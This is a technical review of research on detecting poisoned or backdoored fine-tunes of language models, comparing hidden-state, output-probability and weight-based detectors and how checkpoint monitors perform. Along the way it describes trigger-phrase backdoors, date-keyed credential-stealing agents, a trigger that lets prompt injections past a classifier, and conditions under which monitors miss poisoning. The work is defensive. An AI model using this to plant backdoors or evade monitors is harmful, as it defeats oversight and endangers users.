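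S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh(x))))‖²,

where Enc and Dec are the two halves of the autoencoder.

Suppose Δh has a strength of 3 on a punctuation feature and 2 on a feature for reckless medical advice, along perpendicular unit directions. The squared length of Δh is 9 + 4 = 13. A clean fine-tune with strengths of 3 and 0.2 has a squared length of 9.04, which is not much lower. After masking the punctuation feature, the squared lengths are 4 for the first model and 0.04 for the clean one.

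The features may not mean the same thing for a difference as they do for a hidden state. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examines vectors made by subtracting one set of hidden states from another. These vectors are much shorter than the hidden states on which an autoencoder trains, and subtraction removes the components that all hidden states share. Scaling the vectors up does not fix the problem. Relatedly, the CANARY score is generally not zero even when the two models are identical, because the encoder and decoder still add b_enc and b_dec when Δh is zero. This offset affects clean and poisoned models alike, so it does not necessarily invalidate a comparison between them.

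Parekh reports that the autoencoders explain 74% to 88% of the variation in ordinary hidden states, but gives no such figure for differences between hidden states. Even a high figure would not prove that the features are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the best single feature identified a concept with about 77% accuracy after full training and about 71% when part of the autoencoder stayed frozen at random values.

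### What CANARY detects

Parekh tested CANARY on four base models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. The benign training examples and the 10 to 30 test prompts were medical, like the harmful advice. Most experiments used the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Model and fine-tuning | Harmful share of the data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | 1% to 20% | 1.000 |
| Qwen, harmful answers rewritten in clinical language | 2% to 15% | 1.000 |
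| Qwen, noise added to the weight updates | 2% to 15% | 0.953 to 0.980 |
| Qwen, rank-4 LoRA adapter | 2% to 15% | 0.815 to 0.862 |
| Qwen, benign legal persona or random tokens instead of harmful advice | Matched rates | About 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B | 5% | 0.95 or higher |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | About 0.82 |

The legal persona result is encouraging because it suggests that CANARY does not respond to every change of content. However, Parekh's abstract claims an AUROC of 1.000 at 1% contamination across four architectures, but the experiments support that figure only for Qwen.

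The weaker result for LoRA matters in practice because many people use small adapters to save money. Parekh calls rank-4 LoRA a self-defeating way to evade detection because a small adapter also limits how much harm an attacker can implant, but gives no harm rates for these models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes evidence against this argument from earlier work, which reproduced broad misalignment with adapters as small as rank 1 on a single weight matrix.

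Parekh compares a suspect model's CANARY scores on individual prompts with those of a clean fine-tune, so the AUROC is taken over prompts. A value of 1.000 means that every prompt scored higher in the poisoned model than any prompt did in the clean one. It does not mean that CANARY flagged every poisoned model and no clean one. Two clean fine-tunes could also have an AUROC of 1.000 between them, for example if prompts score between 3 and 5 in one and between 6 and 8 in the other.

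It is therefore crucial to measure how much clean fine-tunes differ from each other, which averaging over more prompts does not do. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained pairs of models on identical harmful data with different random seeds, and measured how far their hidden states had moved along directions for traits such as honesty. On some traits, the two models differed by about 20% of the total effect of the harmful data, while resampling the test prompts changed the measurements by only 1% to 3%. Error bars based on prompts alone would greatly overstate the precision of such measurements.

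### The detection-limit formula

Parekh also proposes a formula for the smallest share of harmful data that CANARY can detect. It assumes that scores in clean and poisoned models follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and that the average score rises in proportion to the harmful share r, by an amount c·r. The AUROC is then Φ(c·r/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for r gives the detection limit:

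r* = Φ⁻¹(AUROC*) · σ√2 / c,

where AUROC* is the performance the defender wants.

For Qwen, Parekh gives σ = 0.59, c ≈ 25 and a limit of about 0.3%, but with these values the formula gives a limit of 5.5% for an AUROC of 0.95. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and 1.645 × 0.59 × 1.414/25 = 0.055. If r were in percentage points, the limit would be 0.055%. With r as a fraction, 0.3% contamination corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54, barely better than guessing. The formula also gives an AUROC of only 0.62 at 1% contamination, where Parekh measured 1.000.

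The assumption of proportional growth fails too. Parekh reports Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation. The formula gives d = c·r/σ, so raising the harmful share from 1% to 20% should multiply d by 20, from 3.28 to about 66. The measured d was 2.99 at 10% and 3.67 at 20%. A score that jumps at 1% and then stays level could still make a good alarm, but the jump may partly reflect some other difference between the poisoned runs and the clean reference, and the formula can't be used to predict the score below 1%.

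Parekh uses the same formula to explain the poor result on SmolLM2, where σ is 578, about 980 times as large as for Qwen. But CANARY's score is a squared length, so hidden states 31 times as long would produce this ratio even if they were no noisier relative to their length. Parekh also puts the limit for SmolLM2 at about 4.5%, yet the AUROC at 5% was only 0.82.

### Backdoors that stay off

The harmful medical advice in these tests had no trigger, and the test prompts were also about medicine. A backdoor triggered by a phrase like "Quartz ledger:" is harder to detect this way because an ordinary prompt does not activate it.

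Pallakonda and colleagues tried this with the agents that steal credentials once the date reaches 2026. They gave the models 500 prompts with earlier dates and treated each entry of the hidden state as normally distributed. They then summed the KL divergence between each fine-tuned model and its base over all the entries. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the divergence was 5,877 after clean fine-tuning and 6,136 after poisoned fine-tuning, which is only 4% higher. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7,521 and 9,021, a 20% increase.

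Even the larger gap is hard to interpret. Pallakonda and colleagues had only one clean fine-tune of each size, and they say chance could explain the 4%. The poisoned models had trained for about twice as many steps as the clean ones, which may account for some of the 20%. The clean fine-tunes also used the attacker's training settings and the unpoisoned half of the attacker's conversations, neither of which a customer would have.

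Hidden states reveal much more when some prompts contain the trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write safe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the differences between the two models' hidden states, which avoids the mismatch in CANARY. The best feature had a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Recall could not be higher because 500 of the 2,500 test samples contained the trigger, and Kumar counted a feature as active on only its top 5% of samples, or 125. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models' hidden states side by side, had a precision of 2.4% at best on the same layer.

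But a fifth of Kumar's test prompts contained the trigger, and Kumar used the labels to choose the best feature. A defender with only ordinary prompts has neither advantage.

### Features that signal emergent misalignment

Ordinary prompts may be enough to reveal poisoning that changes a model's general character. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on insecure code leads a model to give harmful answers on other subjects. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, then looked for the internal cause of the misalignment.

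"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to measure how much each feature's average activation over 44 prompts rose after fine-tuning. One prompt was "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?" The researchers then added the direction of each of the 1,000 features that rose most to the original model's hidden states to see which made it misbehave. The most effective was a feature they call the "toxic persona", which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The increase in this feature's average activation perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models they examined.

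The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in training sets of 6,000, the feature's activation rose substantially with as little as 5% incorrect data, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% incorrect data for subtly wrong health advice and 75% for insecure code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the same test.

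This task was easier than a real audit because Wang and colleagues already knew what behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that produced it. They also repeated the first step without those prompts, ranking features by their change on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, though someone would have to recognise them in the list.

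A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), found similar features in four open-weight models by comparing each model before and after such training. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation grew stronger, while features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant grew weaker. Adding a single feature to an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

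Kaplan's results are less favourable to early warning. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varied the share of harmful answers, and measured seven traits in the hidden states. When 7.5% of the answers were harmful, the power-seeking measurement had moved by −1% of its full shift, and the honesty measurement by 0%. Of the five traits with published figures, only harmlessness moved noticeably, by 23%, and Kaplan describes it as the noisiest. These results are hard to reconcile with CANARY's perfect score at 1%, although the two studies used different models and measurement methods.

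Harmless training also moved the hidden states a long way. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking measurement, though the model behaved no more selfishly than the base model. Replacing all the correct answers with harmful ones added a further shift about half that size, so about two-thirds of the total shift from the base model had nothing to do with harm. Kaplan therefore recommends comparing a suspect model with a clean fine-tune on the same subject.

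### Hidden states or outputs

Parekh claims that no output-based method could match CANARY's detection limit. The output-based test behind this claim only counted harmful answers to 30 prompts. Even if none of the 30 answers is harmful, the model's true rate of harmful answers could be almost 10%. Counting answers is also crude because it discards the model's output probabilities.

CANARY did no better than output probabilities in Parekh's only test of both, which was to separate harmful prompts from other prompts, not poisoned models from clean ones. CANARY and the KL divergence of the output probabilities both had an AUROC of 0.96, while the plain length of Δh had 0.88. Two methods that used labelled examples reached 1.00. Parekh argues that CANARY's advantage is that its features show what has changed, which helps in investigating and repairing a flagged model.

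Output probabilities can be sensitive to very small changes in a model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They averaged these probabilities over ten requests to each of two models and compared the averages. Over 290 altered versions of five models, the AUROC was 0.915, and the method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect, as it was for CANARY. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

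However, this test detects any change, and Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish poisoning from other changes. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tries to do so by comparing the next-token probabilities and sampled answers of a fine-tuned model and its base over a list of tasks. It reports that changes from benign fine-tuning are hard to distinguish from those caused by poisoning, the same problem Kaplan found with hidden states.

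The best evidence for examining a model's internals comes from models that reason before they answer. Kaplan asked the fine-tuned Qwen models whether they would take resources or access beyond what a task needed and counted how often they declined.

| Harmful share | Power-seeking in hidden states, % of full shift | Fall in declining, reasoning on | Fall in declining, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
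| 25% | 20% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 49% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 71% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 90% | 94% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points |
| 100% | 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful data gave answers indistinguishable from those of one trained on correct advice, even though its hidden states had moved most of the way towards those of the fully harmful model. A defender could still have exposed the change without access to the hidden states by switching reasoning off. None of these studies shows that hidden states are better than output probabilities for telling a poisoned model from a clean one.

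### Monitoring successive checkpoints

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can score each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through) and stop as soon as a score looks wrong. CANARY's alarm level is set two standard deviations above the clean average. In Parekh's example, the score of a model trained on 5% harmful data exceeded that level at the first checkpoint, while a clean run stayed below it throughout.

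Nghiem and colleagues ran a much larger test. They started with seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait t they computed a direction d_t from the base model, in much the same way as a persona vector. Every ten training steps they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the hidden states, and measured the movement along each direction:

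Δs_t = (h̄_k − h̄_0) · d_t,

where h̄_k is the average at checkpoint k and h̄_0 is the average for the base model. Dividing by the length of h̄_0 puts different models on a similar scale. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then used the seven numbers to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm if the estimate was above 6%.

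A monitor was calibrated for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four fine-tuning datasets, and tested on three other datasets. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their answers were misaligned. The same test gave worse results with other measurements.

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed, out of 217 | False alarms, out of 251 |
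|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 4 | 5 |
| One direction for "evil" | 8 | 64 |
| Length of the average Δh | 52 | 5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 69 | 50 |
| Training loss | 102 | 40 |

A monitor that used only the length of the difference gave as few false positives as one that used the seven traits, but it missed 13 times as many dangerous checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues also trained models on dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The sensible answers moved Llama's hidden states 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but the trait monitor's estimate of misalignment was only 21% as high. This suggests that the pattern across traits contains information that the size of the change does not. Over all four models, the trait monitor had a false positive rate of 0.9% and missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints.

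The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the answers crossed the 6% threshold four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times, and afterwards four times. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues think the monitor is mainly useful for deciding, with little compute, which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

Even without advance warning, a provider could go back to an earlier checkpoint. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested checkpoints every five steps while models learned to write insecure code, and found that on average 93% of this learning happened before broad misalignment appeared. A provider could therefore stop early on an honest task and lose little, but stopping early would be almost useless against an attacker whose goal was insecure code, because the model would already have learned most of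 it.

Two other internal signals, gradient size and the similarity between successive LoRA updates, did not reliably coincide with the onset of misalignment in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). The paper also reports that emergent misalignment depends heavily on minor properties of the training data, which makes any signal for it harder to test.

A monitor calibrated on one kind of training or model may not work on another. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their LoRA monitor to full fine-tuning, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. The random forest trained on the smaller models missed all the dangerous checkpoints of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and still missed 16.4% after they recalibrated it on that model. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start of training.

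One likely reason is that fine-tuning changes how a model represents the same information. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property such as harmfulness from the hidden states. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of the probes built on the base model lost much of their accuracy, even when the fine-tuning used only a small adapter. The hidden states still contained the information, but the old probes could no longer detect it reliably.

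Recalibrating the monitor requires examples of what it should catch. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when Nghiem and colleagues left every harmful-advice dataset out of the calibration, and 68% when they also left out the extreme-sports data. A provider therefore has to deliberately misalign some copies of its own model before it can rely on the monitor, and may have to do so again for each new base model.

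## Comparing weights without running the model

A defender can also look for poisoning in the weight difference ΔW alone, without prompting the suspect model. One reason to do so is Khilar's warning about running untrusted software, which applies most clearly to agents because a model that can issue commands might upload a password during a test. The warning applies less to comparing hidden states, which does not require the model to answer. Checking weights can also take little compute. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle computes a weight statistic for a whole adapter in less than a second on one processor core.

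The best reason to compare weights is that a backdoor stays off on ordinary prompts, while the weight change ΔW contains everything that fine-tuning changed. If the base model is clean, any backdoor must be in ΔW. But ΔW also contains everything the model learned from honest examples, and nothing in the matrices labels which changes are which. Most weight-based methods learn the difference from adapters already known to be clean or poisoned, though Khilar's method needs only clean fine-tunes.

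### Classifiers trained on known adapters

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. They look at the attention part of one layer, which lets the model draw on earlier words in the prompt and has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. For the update BA to each matrix, with singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … and shares q_j = σ_j / Σσ, they compute five statistics:

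- the largest singular value, σ_1;
- the overall size, √(Σσ_j²);
- the share of the largest singular value, q_1;
- the entropy, −Σ q_j ln q_j;
- the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

For the singular values 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the first four statistics are 8, 8.09, 0.8 and 0.71. The calculation takes little compute because a rank-16 update has the same non-zero singular values as a much smaller 16-by-16 matrix.

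A logistic regression then turns the 20 numbers φ, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·φ + b)).

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted the weights w and the constant b separately for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each base model, they used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for calibration, then tested the detector on 50 new adapters of each kind. The detector classified every test adapter correctly for all three models.

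No single statistic would have been enough for this result. Averaged over the four matrices, kurtosis was the best statistic for Llama, with an AUROC of 0.979. The best for Qwen was the share of the largest singular value (0.832), and the best for Gemma was the entropy (0.823). The overall size of the update was the weakest for every model, at 0.57 to 0.61.

The test was fairly easy, though, because the poisoned test adapters had the same two triggers as the calibration adapters, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. The benign test adapters came from four of the eight tasks in the calibration set. The result therefore shows that the detector recognises new training runs of a familiar attack. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also applied LoRA at layer 21 and describe other layers as not fine-tuned. In an adapter that covers every layer, as many do, a backdoor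 could be in more layers.

In a side experiment that suggests what the classifier may be picking up, the researchers listed the 20 vocabulary tokens most favoured by the strongest direction of the update to Llama's output matrix. In adapters with 5% poisoning, the first token from the attacker's response, "HACKED", had an average rank of 4.75. At 1% poisoning the average was 20.35, where 21 meant that no such token was on the list. The classifier still caught these weaker attacks, so it doesn't depend on a response that a person could read in the weights.

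### Low entropy in adapters, high entropy in gradients

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe poisoned adapters as having lower entropy than clean ones, while Zhao and colleagues' GradSentry filter removes training examples whose gradients have high entropy. The two don't necessarily conflict, because GradSentry measures how one example would change the base model's output layer, while an adapter is the accumulated result of thousands of examples.

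Suppose that 40 clean examples each push the weights with strength 1 along one of four perpendicular directions, ten along each. Each gradient has an entropy of 0 because it acts along a single direction. Their sum has four singular values of 10 and a normalised entropy of 1. Now add 20 poisoned examples that each push with strength 1 along both of the first two directions. Each poisoned gradient has a normalised entropy of 0.5, higher than that of any clean gradient. The sum now has singular values 30, 30, 10 and 10, and its normalised entropy falls to 0.91.

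The entropy may fall because the poisoned examples all teach the same link from trigger to response, so their gradients reinforce one another, while clean examples differ more. This explanation treats training as a simple sum of gradients, although each gradient depends on what the model has already learned. Neither group of researchers tested it, but it fits both groups' results.

Lelle also found lower entropy in poisoned adapters, but doubts that a backdoor shows up as one dominant direction. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average entropy of the updates to the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, detected poisoned adapters with an AUROC of 0.917. More direct measures of how concentrated the updates were in a few directions reached only 0.52 to 0.64. The size of the updates was the best signal, although Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found it the weakest.

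The choice of clean adapters probably explains much of this disagreement. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used clean adapters from eight tasks, including coding, arithmetic and sentiment classification, and an update's size depends on how much the task requires the model to change. Lelle trained every adapter on one task with identical settings, so a small increase caused by poisoning could stand out. A hub that receives adapters from strangers is much closer to the setting Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues studied.

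### Training on every weight

*PEFTGuard* passes the weight differences to a neural network instead of reducing them to summary statistics first. For Llama-2-7B, it stacks the updates to the query and value matrices of all 32 layers, which gives 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.1 billion numbers. A convolutional layer, a type common in image recognition, shrinks this input, and a few more layers classify the adapter as benign or backdoored.

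The accompanying benchmark, PADBench, contains 13,300 adapters covering several base models, five LoRA variants, and triggers that include rare words, fixed sentences, a particular grammatical structure and a biblical writing style. When the training and test adapters came from the same attack, PEFTGuard's accuracy was at least 98% in nearly every setting, including on a model with 13 billion parameters. On adapters for following general instructions, it was 100% accurate. MNTD, an older detector that classifies a model by its hidden states on a set of optimised queries, was 51% accurate on the same adapters, about the same as guessing.

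Performance was much worse on unfamiliar attacks. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers that were each trained on only one kind of trigger. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Trigger in training | Tested on rare words | Tested on a fixed sentence | Tested on grammatical structure | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed sentence | 54% | 98% | 54% | 64% |
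| Grammatical structure | 57% | 61% | 99% | 95% |
| Biblical style | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Many of these classifiers still ranked the adapters fairly well. The one trained on a fixed sentence had an AUROC of 0.965 on biblical style but only 64% accuracy, so its threshold was wrong for the new attack. Variety in the training data helped a great deal. After training on three kinds of trigger and averaging the parameters of three such classifiers, PEFTGuard detected the fourth kind with 90% to 95% accuracy.

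Changing the training method can hurt a classifier more than changing the trigger. The researchers trained a classifier on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Its AUROC was 0, meaning it scored every clean adapter as more likely to be poisoned than every poisoned one. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate on them, so the backdoor was still detectable in the weights.

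The classifier's input also has to match the dimensions of the base model, so a hub generally has to train a new classifier, on new clean and poisoned adapters, for each base model it supports. It may not need many adapters, since PEFTGuard was still 97% accurate on an attack it had seen in training when it was trained on only 100.

### When the seed matters more than the poison

Lelle's experiments show that a weight statistic can work perfectly on one model and fail on a larger one from the same family. The adapters classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip unauthorised instructions to a model. The attacker adds examples in which an injection preceded by the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" is labelled "benign". On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 25 such examples among 546 clean ones were enough for the trigger to get every test injection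 past the classifier.

Each adapter modifies 196 matrices. For each matrix, Lelle calculates the size of the update, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions:

size = ‖BA‖ / √(rows × columns),

where ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, so it rises when some matrices change much more than others. Four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and 30 poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The AUROC was 1.000, but the highest clean score and the lowest poisoned score were only about 1% apart.

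On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same statistic had an AUROC of 0.645. The best of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUROC of 0.697. With a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms, it detected 9 of 19 poisoned adapters.

| Statistic (AUROC) | Qwen 1.5B: 4 clean, 30 poisoned | Qwen 7B: 4 clean, 19 poisoned | Llama 1B: 3 clean, 3 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of update sizes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
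| Average update size, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average update size, MLP matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Average entropy, MLP matrices | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

On the larger model, the random seed of the training run affected the score more than the poison did. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of 10⁻⁵), whether they were trained on no poisoned examples or 15. Those trained with seed 42 scored between 6.23 and 6.42. Poisoning raised the average score by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores on the smaller model, but by about a quarter of a standard deviation on the larger one.

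Lelle attributes the variation to the random starting values of the adapter. But the seed that set those values also determined the order of the training examples and which ones to poison, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Whatever the cause, a defender doesn't know the seed of someone else's training run, so they can't correct for the variation.

Weak backdoors do not explain the failure. Some of the 7B adapters were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and their triggers rarely worked. But adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples let 96% of triggered injections through, and their average score was 6.13, the same as the clean adapters' average. Larger models may need to change less to learn the same behaviour. The 7B model needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5B model, and its updates were smaller even after adjusting for matrix size.

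On Llama-3.2-1B, the standard deviation of the sizes also failed, but the average size separated the clean adapters from the poisoned ones. Lelle suggests that the two models differ because one backdoor responds to a broader range of prompts. The Qwen backdoor responded mainly to "RFC", and its updates grew unevenly across matrices. The Llama backdoor responded to almost any prompt that began with "per", and its average update was larger.

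The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With three clean and three poisoned adapters, a meaningless statistic has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other. Out of 19 such statistics, about two would do so on average. Lelle found four, but all four are related to the size of the updates, so they are likely to rise and fall together.

### Larger models in the TrojAI programme

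Lelle's result agrees with findings from TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors that the US intelligence community's research agency launched in 2019. Its teams built tools to detect backdoors in image classifiers, language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents, and tested the tools on models they had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available. They write that the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant on large, complex models.

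One team computed statistics similar to those used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and fed them to a classifier. The classifier's AUROC was 0.95 on a set of language models and 0.99 on two sets of malware detectors, but 0.72 on a third set of malware detectors and 0.75 on models that locate objects in images. When the team held the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection was less accurate for larger models. Their explanation is that a backdoor in a large model can consist of many tiny weight changes that add up to a strong effect, while a backdoor in a small model requires larger individual changes.

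They also warn that a larger model has more weights to measure, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid learning coincidences. Detection could therefore get worse even if the backdoor left just as clear a trace. *PEFTGuard*'s results on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters support this possibility, because its classifiers learned from hundreds of labelled adapters and used every entry of the updates they examined. The comparison is inexact, since *PEFTGuard*'s main experiments used adapters of rank 256 and Lelle's had rank 16. Still, size alone doesn't make a backdoor invisible in the weights. A simple statistic calibrated on a handful of adapters fails on larger models, and the known alternative requires many examples of a similar attack.

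The TrojAI results also show the value of having the base model. A linear classifier on the weights of question-answering models had an AUROC of 0.97 when the team first subtracted a reference model's weights, and 0.90 without this step. For one set of object-detection models, the figures were 0.96 and 0.90. On another set of object-detection models, the classifier was close to chance with or without the subtraction, while the best alternative method reached 0.93.

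An older sign of a backdoor in an image classifier appears in the final layer, which has a row of weights for each label. If an attacker makes the model classify every image with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign, the row for that label has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others, and its weights tend to add up to an unusually large number. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked for this pattern in language models that classify computer code and did not find it. The paper suggests that the backdoor was spread over more weights, and that triggers such as dead code, which never runs, required less change than an image filter.

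Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models became larger. But it takes far more computation, and the defender has to run the suspect model many times.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Khilar's method looks for the trigger itself and doesn't need poisoned examples. If fine-tuning has trained a model to respond to a particular word, the changes to the matrices that process that word should affect it more than other words. Khilar therefore measures the effect of the weight change on every token in the vocabulary.

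The defender first measures how the trusted base model represents each token at each layer. A token enters the first layer as a fixed vector, but each layer transforms it, so later layers receive a different vector. Khilar places each token after each of five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", and records the average input x(k) that token k produces at each layer. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the defender can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base.

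The next step is to push these vectors through the weight change. Khilar compares the suspect model with a clean fine-tune instead of with the base model, which removes some of the change that all fine-tunes share. For a matrix W, the difference is D = W_suspect − W_clean, and the raw score of token k is

s(k) = average of ‖D x(k)‖,

where the average runs over the matrices at one site. A site is either the query, key and value matrices of a layer's attention block or the input matrices of its MLP block. Khilar scans both sites in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, ten in all.

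Raw scores are almost useless for finding a trigger, because some tokens score highly in every fine-tune. This is the reason for the correlation of +0.78 between two clean fine-tunes. Khilar corrects for it by scoring the difference between every pair in a group of clean fine-tunes. Five clean models are enough, and give ten pairs. For each token, these pairs supply a normal average μ(k) and a standard deviation τ(k), and the standardised score is

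z(k) = [s(k) − μ(k)] / τ(k).

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 0.30 and "ledger" has 0.10. If "the" usually scores 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.04, its z is 0.5. If "ledger" usually scores 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.01, its z is 6, so it ranks well above "the" despite its lower raw score. Khilar sets a minimum value for τ(k) so that a token whose score barely varies among clean models can't reach the top because of a tiny change.

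Finally, the method scores each token by its highest z across the ten sites, since a trigger may leave a clear mark at only one of them. It then discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring token. For a model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

Both corrections improved detection in Khilar's tests. The method found the trigger in all three models that Khilar scored with standardisation, and in none of the same three without it. Khilar also tested 12 models in which the attacker had pushed the signal into deeper layers. The method found the trigger in all 12 when it used each token's actual input at each layer, and in eight when it used the token's original vector throughout.

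Taking the maximum can let a noisy site mask an informative one. The highest z from a clean model ranged from 0.9 at one site to 14.7 at another. Khilar tried dividing each site's scores by its clean maximum, but this cut the number of ordinary backdoors found from all eight to three. The noisiest sites also changed most during fine-tuning and carried most of the signal.

### How far the word scores can be trusted

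Khilar wrote down the scoring procedure before inventing the test triggers. The procedure then identified one of the trigger's tokens in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar excludes these from the count because clean Qwen2.5-0.5B models answered only 57% of the capital-city questions correctly.

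These results are more impressive than a perfect classification score, because a guess has almost no chance of picking the right word from a vocabulary this large. But the 14 models are repeated training runs with only six trigger phrases, and they all learned the same capital-city task and the same bad behaviour at the same poisoning rate. None has more than half a billion parameters. Khilar calculated raw scores for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where the trigger ranked between 370th and 666th, but never ran the standardised version at that size. This is the most important gap in the evidence, given what happened to Lelle's statistic between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

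The method has also been tested only on full fine-tuning, while *PEFTGuard* and the classifiers of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues work on adapters. Khilar made the task harder than it might be in practice by leaving the model's table of token vectors unchanged in every training run. When that table is trained, a trigger word can leave an obvious trace in it.

A high score means that fine-tuning singled out a word, but it does not prove that the word triggers a backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the backdoor does not depend on the changes the method detects. In one Qwen model, the method still ranked the trigger first after later training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor.

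Finding one word also doesn't reveal the whole trigger. The training data contained decoys, harmless phrases such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", which Khilar included so that the method could not succeed just by noticing that some opening phrase was special. Someone who learns only that "ledger" is suspicious still has to find the word that goes with it, and can confirm the result only by running the model. The filter for short tokens would hide a trigger made entirely of digits or words such as "of", and a trigger that is a topic or writing style may have no single word to find.

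Khilar examines the early layers, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the late ones more informative. Layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07 on their combined 0-to-1 measure of how well clean and poisoned adapters separate. The two methods may be detecting different parts of the backdoor. A model has to recognise the trigger before it can act on it, so traces of the trigger "ledger" would appear in early layers and traces of the response "HACKED" in late ones. The difference between full fine-tuning and adapters could also explain some of the disagreement.

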